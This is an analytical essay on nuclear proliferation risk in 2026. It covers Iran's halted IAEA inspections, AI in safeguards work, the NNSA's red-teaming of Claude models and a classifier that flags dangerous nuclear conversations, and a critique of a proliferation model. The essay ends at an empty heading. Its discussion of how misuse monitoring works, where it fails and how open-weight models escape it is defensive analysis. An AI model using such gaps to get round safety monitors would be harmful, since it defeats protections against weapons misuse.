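The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, hitting Natanz, Bushehr and other sites, and the inspectors stopped work once more. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum setting out the broad terms of a peace. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to follow. But the agency had no access to any declared Iranian facility between early June and early September, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany.

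Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station for four days in September. It was the only site they inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5% and is the site that matters least to the dispute.

The IAEA's latest report, sent to governments on 13 November 2026, is confidential, but news agencies have seen it. The agency still does not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is, what state it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. It also cannot verify what has happened to the uranium enriched to 60%, though it believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In February the agency and Western governments thought that most of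 the stock had survived (Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*), but the agency has not checked the material for almost eighteen months.

Iran told the IAEA in February that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it cited continuing American threats against its nuclear sites and an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran has some reason to fear disclosure, because an honest list of where it keeps its uranium would also help anyone choosing targets, and President Trump had said of Iran in the autumn, "We blow them up or make a deal." But the IAEA holds that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and says that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped damage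 in June 2025, and the risk of revealing a hidden stockpile is a weaker reason to keep inspectors out of those.

### What bombing can destroy

Enrichment plants are fixed, valuable and hard to replace, which makes them good targets for attack as well as good subjects for inspection. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group headed by the former weapons inspector David Albright, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) also describes satellite images of destroyed plants that had prepared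 uranium for enrichment and of a damaged centrifuge factory. Iranian officials have said that the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium.

This is a large loss because Iran took decades to build the industry, and rebuilding it under bombardment, with suppliers being watched, will be hard.

Iran will not have to learn everything again, however. Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, which must have deprived the programme of some experience, but thousands of other people who had worked in its plants know which centrifuge designs worked and how the early ones failed. In December 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country's own expertise would allow it to rebuild the damaged sites, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). PressTV is a state broadcaster and Eslami has an incentive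 to sound confident, but his claim is more plausible than it would have been in 1985, when Iran had no such workforce.

Iran's uranium is a more immediate problem. At 60% enrichment, nearly all of the work needed to reach weapons grade is already done, so Iran could finish with a much smaller plant than it needed to start. The Institute for Science and International Security's finding of "no identifiable route" covers only the bombed plants, not the centrifuges that Iran may have made and stored since 2021 or the plant at Isfahan. The tunnels at Isfahan were heavily damaged, and Iran says the plant was attacked, but no inspector has confirmed its condition. The Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names another tunnel complex, near Natanz, as a possible place for Iran to rebuild.

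Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had the capacity to enrich further, but inspectors were checking its HEU so often that they would probably have noticed a diversion within weeks. Since then, Iran has had much less enrichment capacity and almost no inspection. Rauf considers the attacks a blow to both the nuclear programme and the verification system. Whether this trade-off made an Iranian bomb less likely depends mostly on how many centrifuges survived outside the bombed plants. Inspectors are best placed to find out, but they have lost their access.

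Inspectors' reports carry weight partly because other governments are willing to act on them, so inspection and force are not simple alternatives. But a state that expects to be attacked whatever it declares has less reason to declare anything.

### When the alarm goes off

The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report a breach to the Security Council. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but put off the report at successive meetings for 15 months, to give Iran time to change course. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the speech in which the four Western powers proposed making the report, concedes that the delay had not improved Iran's cooperation. The speech also deplores the absence of inspections. The United States, one of the four powers, had helped to end those inspections by bombing Iran.

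The resolution passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions. It was the first such report on Iran in twenty years, but it will probably lead to little, because Russia and China can veto any action by the Council. Older Council resolutions ordering Iran to stop enriching came back into force in 2025, though Iran rejects their legitimacy. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran had still not done so a month later.

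Iran's case shows a limit of inspections that better technology would not remove. The IAEA noticed Iran's lack of cooperation at once and published detailed reports on it every three months. A future violator will look at the harm that discovery brought Iran, which came mainly from two governments' bombs and sanctions, not from the Security Council.

### AI as an inspector's assistant

Inspectors and customs officers have far more data than they can read, so AI could clearly help them. The best-measured example is a two-year project described in NTI's *Signals in the Noise*. NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group in Washington, applied machine learning to public trade records to look for companies involved in illicit nuclear trade. The software saved analysts hundreds of hours and helped them identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier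 manual work had. In a test on more than four million records, it produced 50 new leads. At least ten of the names that the project identified later went onto an American export control list.

Those ten listings are the best evidence that the method finds real offenders, though the government may have had its own information about some of them. A lead is only a reason to look further, and too many leads can easily overwhelm the analysts who follow them up. If ten shipments in every million serve a secret programme, a system that catches all ten but also flags one innocent shipment in a hundred would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million shipments. Fifty leads from four million records are manageable, but a system that flags so few could also miss many illicit shipments.

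NTI acknowledges that trade patterns differ between regions and that some countries publish much less data than others. A pilot project on trade records is far from enough to support its suggestion that it may one day be impossible for a proliferator to escape detection.

Pan and Cheng, two non-proliferation researchers, describe other uses of AI. NNSA has worked on AI tools to find secret production of fissile material and illicit purchases. Two American national laboratories are developing a model that would monitor a reprocessing plant's operating data and alert inspectors to anything unusual. The IAEA sees a use for AI in reviewing surveillance footage, which would free inspectors for other work. Language models could advise exporters on whether a product needs a licence and help customs officers recognise it. Most of these tools were planned or in development when Pan and Cheng wrote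 in 2025, and the two researchers give no figures for how well any of them works.

Data will remain scarce because few secret enrichment programmes have ever come to light. A model therefore has few real examples to learn from, and the next programme may not resemble them. An inspector who accuses a government also has to show the Board why, and an unexplained score from a computer would not persuade anyone who doubted the accusation.

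AI also cannot give inspectors access to nuclear sites. The IAEA saw activity at Natanz and Fordow in satellite images in early 2026 but could not confirm its purpose, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Better software might rank the possible explanations, but inspectors would still have to visit the sites to confirm which one was right.

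### Who governs AI's part in this?

The nuclear institutions have made little progress on AI. Pan and Cheng point out that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models and cannot update its guidance as fast as the technology changes. Diplomatic forums move slowly because they need consensus. Few of the diplomats know much about AI, and until 2025 the forums mostly discussed its military uses, such as automated command of nuclear forces. Pan and Cheng proposed a tax on AI developers that would rise with the danger of their models, and credits for companies that build tools to counter proliferation. They admit that the danger may be impossible to quantify precisely, which would make the tax very hard to set.

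They also hoped that the NPT's Review Conference, which members hold about every five years, would take up the beneficial uses of AI in 2026. Instead, negotiators removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft of the outcome document, according to Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The removal is weak evidence of what most governments think, because the document needed every member's consent and a single objection could have been enough to remove the passage. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in December 2025.

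Specialists have begun to act outside these forums. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed limits on genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later adopted seven principles. One is that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Another is that AI governance must strengthen non-proliferation, and that nuclear research should become more resistant to misuse as AI improves. The principles also support using AI for monitoring and verification, as long as it does not weaken existing standards for explaining findings and tracing the data behind them.

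The principles use the word "must", but they are not binding and have no means of enforcement. Even the IAEA's safeguards agreements, which are legally binding, have not stopped Iran from keeping inspectors out. The more practical proposal from Herzog and colleagues is a standing forum where AI developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They argue that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often not restricted models that make them money.

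## What can AI systems add to nuclear expertise now?

AI companies usually learn of a model's dangers before governments do, but nuclear weapons are a partial exception. A company cannot easily judge whether its model's answers about weapons are correct, because the people who could check them work for governments and may not disclose what they know. Most of the evidence about what AI adds to nuclear expertise is therefore secret. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and covers how the company monitors for misuse more than what the models can do.

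### Public ingredients, secret results

The open literature covers nuclear physics, reactor engineering and the principles of the main enrichment methods. Weapon designs and much of the engineering of enrichment plants are classified or commercially secret. AI companies train their models largely on public text, so the models' nuclear knowledge should cover the principles broadly but include few of the practical details.

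A model could still produce something secret, because the American secrecy law that applied to the Livermore physicists also covers designs worked out from public sources. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, a commentary from Princeton's centre for technology policy. Like the Livermore physicists, Phillips never had to build anything. Language models are trained on far more of the open literature than he had read, and the commentary calls it "not unimaginable" that AI developers will run into the same law.

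To find out whether its model can work out nuclear secrets, a company would have to try to make the model do so, and its staff might not recognise a correct answer. Anthropic says the sensitivity of weapons information makes it hard for a private company to assess this risk alone.

### Testing in a secure setting

Anthropic therefore went to the NNSA, the agency that maintains the American arsenal. The company dates the formal partnership to February 2024, and testing began that April. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts were "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or looking for its weaknesses by trying to make it fail. They wanted to know whether people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

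The tests took place in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used one of the most advanced commercial models in such a setting before. The arrangement lets government specialists draw on classified knowledge when they question the model and judge its answers, without passing that knowledge to the company. It also leaves outsiders with very little to examine:

| Who has it | What they have |
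|---|---|
| The public | the dates of the partnership, the names of some early models tested, and a few scores for a monitoring tool |
| Anthropic | high-level metrics and guidance from the NNSA, and a list of warning signs |
| The NNSA | the detailed results |

Anthropic publishes no results from these tests, so readers can't tell whether the NNSA found the models harmless, mildly useful or worrying, or whether newer models did better than older ones. The decision to build a monitoring tool afterwards is weak evidence that the results were worrying, since a careful company might build one before its models became dangerous.

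### A filter for nuclear conversations

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could share with people who lack access to classified information. Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

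Telling dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones is difficult because a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb maker can ask similar questions, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out when Anthropic announced its classifier that August. An overly strict classifier gets in the way of nuclear engineering students, but a lax one misses the people it is meant to find.

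The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts instead of real conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 prompts, some worrying and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

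In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

### What the scores are worth

These three figures also show roughly what share of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, so all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. For both percentages to be right, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. If the test used about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about eleven of the harmful ones.

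Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would still make no mistakes on 80 of them nearly half the time. In real use, most of the flags from such a classifier could be wrong, as with the software that searches trade records for smugglers, because Anthropic expects nuclear conversations to be rare and most of them are presumably harmless.

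The overall accuracy of 96.2% is even less informative, because it depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. If only one real conversation in ten thousand were harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

Synthetic tests show that the classifier has learned the distinction the NNSA had in mind, at least in clear cases. They also let two organisations check each other's work even though both have secrets to keep, and give developers a fixed set of examples for comparing versions. But the people who write the prompts decide what a dangerous conversation looks like, so the tests can't show how the classifier would handle one that nobody thought of. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds of testing, so unless the final round used new prompts, the scores probably overstate its performance somewhat.

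Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other AI safeguards. Anthropic found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the invented ones. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, presumably the Israeli and American attacks on Iran that June. Another Anthropic system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, used the wider context to correctly identify these as harmless discussions of the news.

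The classifier raised no false alarms in testing, and the company took this as a sign that it would leave legitimate discussion alone, but in real use it flagged some. A second system corrected these errors, which is reassuring, but false alarms of this kind will come in bursts whenever a nuclear crisis is in the news.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts sent by some of its own red-teamers, who were doing routine testing and did not know it was running. This is a better test than one in which the testers know about the classifier. But these were still professionals imitating misuse. Anthropic's account gives no example of a real attempt, and there may have been none. Without known cases, nobody can calculate how many real attempts the classifier misses.

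Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar tools with the NNSA, but adoption is voluntary.

### Objections to the whole exercise

Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, and co-authors Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that discussion of dangerous uses of AI has concentrated on "hypothetical and narrow" themes, chiefly whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They think this has crowded out a much-needed discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets.

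This argument is about priorities, and it could be right even if the NNSA's tests were flawless. A company that publicises its work against nuclear misuse can seem careful in general, while its policy on military customers gets less scrutiny. The argument does not show that the hypothetical danger is small.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the public should decide how much harm from AI is tolerable. Cold War engineers developed risk analysis partly for nuclear systems, and their work led to limits on danger that society came to accept. No government process has yet agreed on such limits for AI, so each company decides for itself how dangerous a model must be before it takes stronger precautions, and can later change that threshold.

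Another objection is that failing to extract secrets from a model proves little if the model was never trained on classified material. The model may have contained no secrets, so the result does not show that the testers asked the right questions. It also shows little about a future model trained on better data, and a classifier built on the lessons of such a test might have the same gaps.

The objection is sound for leaked secrets, but a model can also work things out from public sources, as Phillips and the Livermore physicists did. A tester who knows the secret answer can judge how close the model gets, and can repeat the test on later models. The classifier also examines what users ask for, which can be worrying even if the model cannot help them. So the tests have some value, but a clean result would show only that the NNSA's testers had not obtained anything dangerous from that model.

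### Twelve pages on biology, five sentences on nuclear weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which dangerous abilities in a model would call for stronger precautions. The May 2025 version still grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the same thresholds. One of these, added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic 2026). This threshold fitted the history of nuclear weapons well, since only states have ever made them.

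The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version commits it to keeping strong protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company revised the policy again in May, changing the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses the change.

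The company's system cards, the long documents that accompany each new model, have changed in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, gives nuclear and radiological risk a single paragraph of five sentences, followed by about twelve pages on biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and has no section on nuclear weapons:

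| Field | Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | Fable and Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | expert testing, trials with volunteers and automated tests, with scores | expert testing, a planning exercise and automated tests, with scores |
| Chemistry | no tests by Anthropic; monitoring of use | ratings by three experts |
| Nuclear | no tests by Anthropic; NNSA results unpublished | no section |

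The September card has one broader threshold that could cover nuclear work. It applies to models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as energy or weapons development. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not meet this threshold, because the model had not doubled the pace of the company's AI research and was not close to replacing its researchers. Those findings are reasonable evidence about AI research but only indirect evidence about nuclear engineering.

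The pattern continued in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) names cybersecurity and biology as the fields in which the public version has strong AI safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of the models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses weapons under the heading "Biological Threats". This doesn't mean that Anthropic has stopped monitoring nuclear conversations or working with the NNSA, but readers will learn less from the company's documents about how the newest models affect nuclear risk than about how they affect the risk from viruses.

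Secrecy explains part of the difference, since a published list of the weapons questions a model answers well would help people trying to build weapons. Priorities probably explain some of it too. Biological materials are much easier to obtain than HEU, and the Frontier Model Forum's workshops treated access to material as the main obstacle to nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it concentrates on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics.

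A commentary in TIME criticises the industry more widely for this imbalance. According to the commentary, some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no such detail about chemical attacks or improvised explosives. It suggests that companies have retreated from some safety commitments partly because they lack the classified data to fulfil them. Anthropic's September card partly addresses the criticism about chemistry, but no company can fill the nuclear gap without a government's help.

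### Has anyone measured nuclear uplift?

Uplift is the ability that a person or group gains from an AI system beyond what their existing tools provide. To measure it, researchers give similar people the same task, let only some use the AI, and have experts grade the results. No public study appears to have done this for nuclear weapons.

Biology provides examples of such evidence. In one trial in the February system card, participants who could use the model did about twice as well on a creative biology task as those who could not, though the expert judges did not consider any single plan likely to succeed. For the September card, Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group ran a harmless exercise in which five teams planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, and two of the five biologists specialized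 in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the other teams, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

This suggests that AI can close much of the gap between a generally trained scientist and a specialist when the task is to write a plan. But there were only five teams, and none had to carry out a plan.

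The published work on AI and nuclear weapons does not measure whether a model could help an engineer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), developed by the AI company Scale AI and CSIS, tests models' leanings on nuclear policy, which are not evidence of technical ability. It compares eight families of models on scenarios about escalation, proliferation and arms control, and the answers vary a good deal with the country in the scenario. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the two organisations want to know how models respond to policy questions before governments rely on them.

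*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* is closer to the subject, but its figures come from a mathematical model with six illustrative scenarios, not from tests on people. In that model, AI quickly shortens design work, while producing fissile material imposes "hard stops".

Red-teaming by the NNSA can show that a model gives a dangerous answer, but not how much better off the person asking would be than someone with a good library. Measuring that would take an uplift study. The Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s showed what physicists could do with a library and no AI, so it was in effect the control group for such a study. A government could repeat the experiment with an AI model and compare the results. The graders would need clearances and the result would almost certainly be secret, so such a study may already exist without public knowledge.

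A study of how much AI helps people design a weapon would not show how much it helps them enrich uranium. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how long people with and without AI take to get an enrichment plant working, and no one is going to build two plants for that comparison.

### What the models can do in late 2026

The newest AI models can do skilled scientific and engineering work. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

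A system with these abilities is not necessarily a good nuclear engineer, because in each of these cases someone can check the answer quickly. A computer verifies the proof, other physicists can follow the calculation, and an engineer can switch the device on. Testing an answer in an enrichment plant is slow and expensive, and much of what the plant's staff learn never reaches the public text on which models train.

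The September system card contains evidence on how models behave when their work is harder to check. Biology and chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 very reliable for reviewing literature and strong on planning. They also found that it rarely produced new ideas, made optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Experts caught these errors more often than other users, who tended to build on them. The test version had some AI safeguards removed, which may have made these faults worse. A later model may have fewer faults.

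A weak nuclear programme would struggle to cope with such an adviser, as Khan's customers did with his faulty plans. An experienced team would notice the mistakes but would also need less help.

Uplift also depends on what the user already has. Anthropic measures its models against the tools available in 2023, which included search engines and a large open literature. Those tools already gave a physicist designing a simple bomb on paper so much help that even an excellent model might add little except speed. Someone running an unfamiliar plant gets less help from them and so has more to gain from a model, but the model can offer less because its training data included fewer examples.

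In late 2026, an AI model can very probably save a team with engineers a good deal of time on ordinary work such as reading, programming, planning and troubleshooting. The public does not know how much specifically nuclear skill it adds. Models improved quickly in biology once developers and outside experts began to measure them there, which is a reason not to assume that the amount of nuclear skill is small.

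### Models that nobody monitors

The NNSA classifier covers only conversations with Claude. Other developers release "open-weight" models, meaning they publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can download these models and run them privately. Several model families in the nuclear policy benchmark, including DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, have open-weight versions.

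The developer of an open-weight model does not see what people ask private copies of it, so it cannot flag a worrying conversation, close an account or report a pattern to the authorities. It also cannot recall those copies if someone later finds that the model is more dangerous than it seemed. The developer must therefore do any testing or filtering before it publishes the model.

A monitored service keeps a record of who asked, as export controls do. A government running a secret weapons programme has good reason to avoid leaving one with an American company. The classifier is therefore more likely to catch amateurs than states, although amateurs have the least chance of obtaining HEU.

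Open-weight models matter as well as the best closed ones. If open models keep improving, an ability that exists today only under a company's monitoring will later be available without it. The classifier could still delay misuse, giving inspectors, exporters and guards time to strengthen controls on material. The length of that delay is hard to estimate without knowing which nuclear abilities the closed models already have, and the NNSA's results are secret.

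Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier for governments to test. The NNSA needed a partnership with Anthropic and a special computing arrangement to test Claude on classified subjects, but it can download an open-weight model and test it in its own laboratories without the developer's involvement. Other nuclear-armed states can do the same. They can also train a downloaded model further on their own secret records, which would give it the material that public models lack, but somebody might then steal that model.

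## If AI supplied the expertise, how far would the barrier fall?

Public evidence doesn't show how much nuclear skill AI models have, but simple arithmetic shows what would follow if they had a great deal. Suppose that expertise limits a share *s* of the time a weapons project takes, and that AI makes that share *k* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The fraction of the original time left is then:

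(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured *s* for a nuclear programme.

| Share limited by expertise (*s*) | Time left if AI makes it 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 41% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 21% | 20% |

A ten-year project would take 6.4 years if *s* is 0.4 and 2.8 years if *s* is 0.8. Making the AI even faster would save little more time. The same formula is known in computing as Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program can gain from extra processors when some of its steps must run one after another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to people working with AI and argues that the new part of a task sets the limit.

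In the formula, a project's steps happen one after another. If engineers design machines while builders put up the hall, faster design saves no time unless the builders were waiting for it. But *s* can also be larger than the time people spend thinking. When a state builds the wrong machine for lack of good advice, as Pakistan arguably did, the years of wasted construction also count toward *s*.

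Most of the dispute about AI and the fissile-material barrier is about *s*. Kemp thinks that most states can now build a centrifuge and that the hard part is running a research programme. If AI can advise, plan and manage, his view implies a large *s*. Montgomery says that before a state can absorb a new technology it needs, among other things, money, industry and an organisation able to focus and experiment. AI can supply only some of these, so his view implies a smaller *s*.

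Companies that already have the expertise give a rough idea of how long the rest takes. Urenco expects to need about six years from the start of construction to first production at its new facility in New Mexico. The successful weapons programmes launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, and the three later successes averaged about 17. If six of those years would remain without the expertise problem, *s* would be about 0.14 for the early programmes and 0.65 for the later ones. AI that made the work limited by expertise ten times faster would then save the early programmes less than a year and the later ones nearly ten years, so both would take six or seven years.

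That comparison is crude, because Urenco is building on a commercial scale, and it added a single cascade at the same site in under two years. Many of the later programmes also lost time to foreign pressure or wavering leaders, and better engineering advice would not have prevented those delays. Still, the comparison suggests that AI would help slow programmes much more than fast ones, and that the time saved would depend heavily on why a programme is slow.

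### The chance of success

Three of the ten weapons projects launched since 1970 had succeeded by 2012. A formula about speed therefore misses part of the problem, because expertise can also determine whether a project succeeds at all.

A hypothetical project with five difficult steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, has a 33% chance of succeeding overall. If AI raises the chance for three of the steps to 95%, the overall chance becomes 55%, even if the project takes just as long. But if one step has only a 5% chance and AI can't improve it, the overall chance can't exceed 5%.

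A faster project is also less likely to be discovered before it finishes. If a secret project has a 10% chance of discovery each year, a ten-year project has a 35% chance of finishing in secret. The chance rises to 51% for a project that takes 6.4 years and 74% for one that takes 2.8 years. AI could therefore make secret programmes more likely to finish undetected, even if they were no harder to detect in a given year. Other governments would also have less time to act after a discovery.

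### A model of hiding and finding

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the political scientists David Allison and Stephen Herzog model the contest between secrecy and detection. They describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast.

The model's capability index measures how well technology, including AI, 3D printing and simulation software, helps a state pursue a bomb undetected. Its detection index measures how well inspectors and intelligence services can find such a programme. Capability starts at 20 and detection at 50 because Allison and Herzog judge that detection is well ahead today.

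Capability grows along an S-curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. The ceiling stands for physical limits such as the supply of material. The model includes three growth paths:

- "Limited AI" doubles capability about every three years at first, and AI models level off at roughly the ability of good graduate students.
- "Disruptive AI" doubles it about every 25 months, a pace based partly on the time between two generations of OpenAI's models.
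- "Transformative AI" doubles it every seven months.

Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to adopt new tools after a crisis. It rises to 59 in two steps on the ordinary path, and to 82 in three larger steps on the better path, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot". The gap between capability and detection determines the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed. The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. In some runs, opportunism makes attempts up to four times as frequent once capability is far ahead of detection.

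The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years:

| AI growth | Ordinary detection | Better detection | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Better detection, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33% chance of at least one, and an expected 1.44 means a 76% chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If AI improves very fast, they think governments would do better to restrict the technology itself and reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

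### Testing the model

The results depend almost entirely on when capability overtakes detection. In the model, an attempt has about a 98% chance of being discovered when detection is ten points ahead of capability, and about a 12% chance when it is ten points behind. Allison and Herzog set a minimum of 10%, however far detection lags, because something may always give a programme away.

Each year after the crossing therefore adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts. With ordinary detection, the crossing comes after about 6.3 years on the slowest path, 4.4 on the middle one and 1.1 on the fastest. Multiplying the years that remain by 0.045 gives almost exactly the published results. (This calculation uses the paper's fifth equation. Its second has a sign reversed, so that detection would improve as proliferators pulled ahead.)

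Ten years at that rate give 0.45, the most the model can produce before counting opportunism, however fast AI improves. The fastest path already reaches 0.40. The number mainly reflects the assumed attempt rate and detection floor, rather than what AI would do.

The benefits of better detection also depend on timing. In the slowest case, better detection seems to remove the risk only because the run ends after ten years, with capability at about 80 and detection at 82. Capability would overtake detection about four months later, so a longer run would show the risk returning unless detection kept improving. On the fastest path, better detection barely changes the result because it delays the crossing by only about four months.

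The attempt rate is a judgement. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technologically advanced states, which know how to make fissile material but have no weapons, each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 attempts a year in total. They check this against four secret efforts uncovered since 1991. Two of those began before 1991, and counting only the other two gives about 0.06 a year. Two cases in 34 years are very little to go on, and would fit a true rate anywhere from under 0.01 to about 0.2. The count also leaves out any programmes that were never discovered.

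The ten states in the model already have the expertise, so they are an odd choice for estimating what AI's expertise would change. AI would matter more to states that lack it. If twenty more states gained the same ability and had the same slight inclination to use it, the attempt rate and the results would both triple. The opportunism runs partly allow for this and raise the model's maximum result to 1.8, but the multiplier of four is also a judgement.

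The ceiling is the weakest part of the model for the question of fissile material. Material limits are supposed to hold proliferators back, but a ceiling of 120 is about twice the ordinary detection level. On the faster paths, capability overtakes detection long before it nears the ceiling, so the ceiling hardly constrains anything. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings from 100 to 140, all well above the detection level. With a ceiling of 50, equal to today's detection level, the same equations give about 0.03 undetected attempts on the fastest path, with or without opportunism.

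The model can't show whether AI would overcome the material barrier, because its result depends on how high the barrier is assumed to be, and a ceiling of 50 is no better supported than one of 120. The growth rates have a similar problem, because they come from chips, AI models and 3D printing, but the model applies them to everything a proliferator needs. In the simpler formula, that is close to assuming that *s* is 1.

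The model also treats an attempt as a single event with one chance of discovery, but an enrichment programme lasts for years. If the 10% floor applied separately to each year of a seven-year programme, the chance of escaping notice would fall from 90% to 48%. Many undetected attempts would still fail, as most projects since 1970 have, although AI might improve their chances of success.

One of the paper's policy conclusions is partly wrong. The paper says that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk on the fastest path. By its own equation, the chance of escaping discovery would fall only from 90% to 85%, which cuts the risk by about 6%. The paper's appendix finds that even lowering the floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by only about a quarter, which is consistent with the equation.

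Allison and Herzog make a good argument that doesn't depend on their numbers. Companies improve AI because it is profitable, while inspectors wait for budgets, legal authority and agreement among governments, so detection may fall behind even if nobody intends it to. They also question whether Montgomery's lessons from centrifuges apply to AI. They argue that states are likely to have people who can work with general-purpose AI because it is already in everyday use. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations.

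The comparison with drones only partly supports them. Ukraine's drone racers had practised with real machines that were cheap and easy to replace. Someone who uses AI at a desk every day learns to work with it, but gets no such practice with an enrichment plant.

### More ideas than anyone can test

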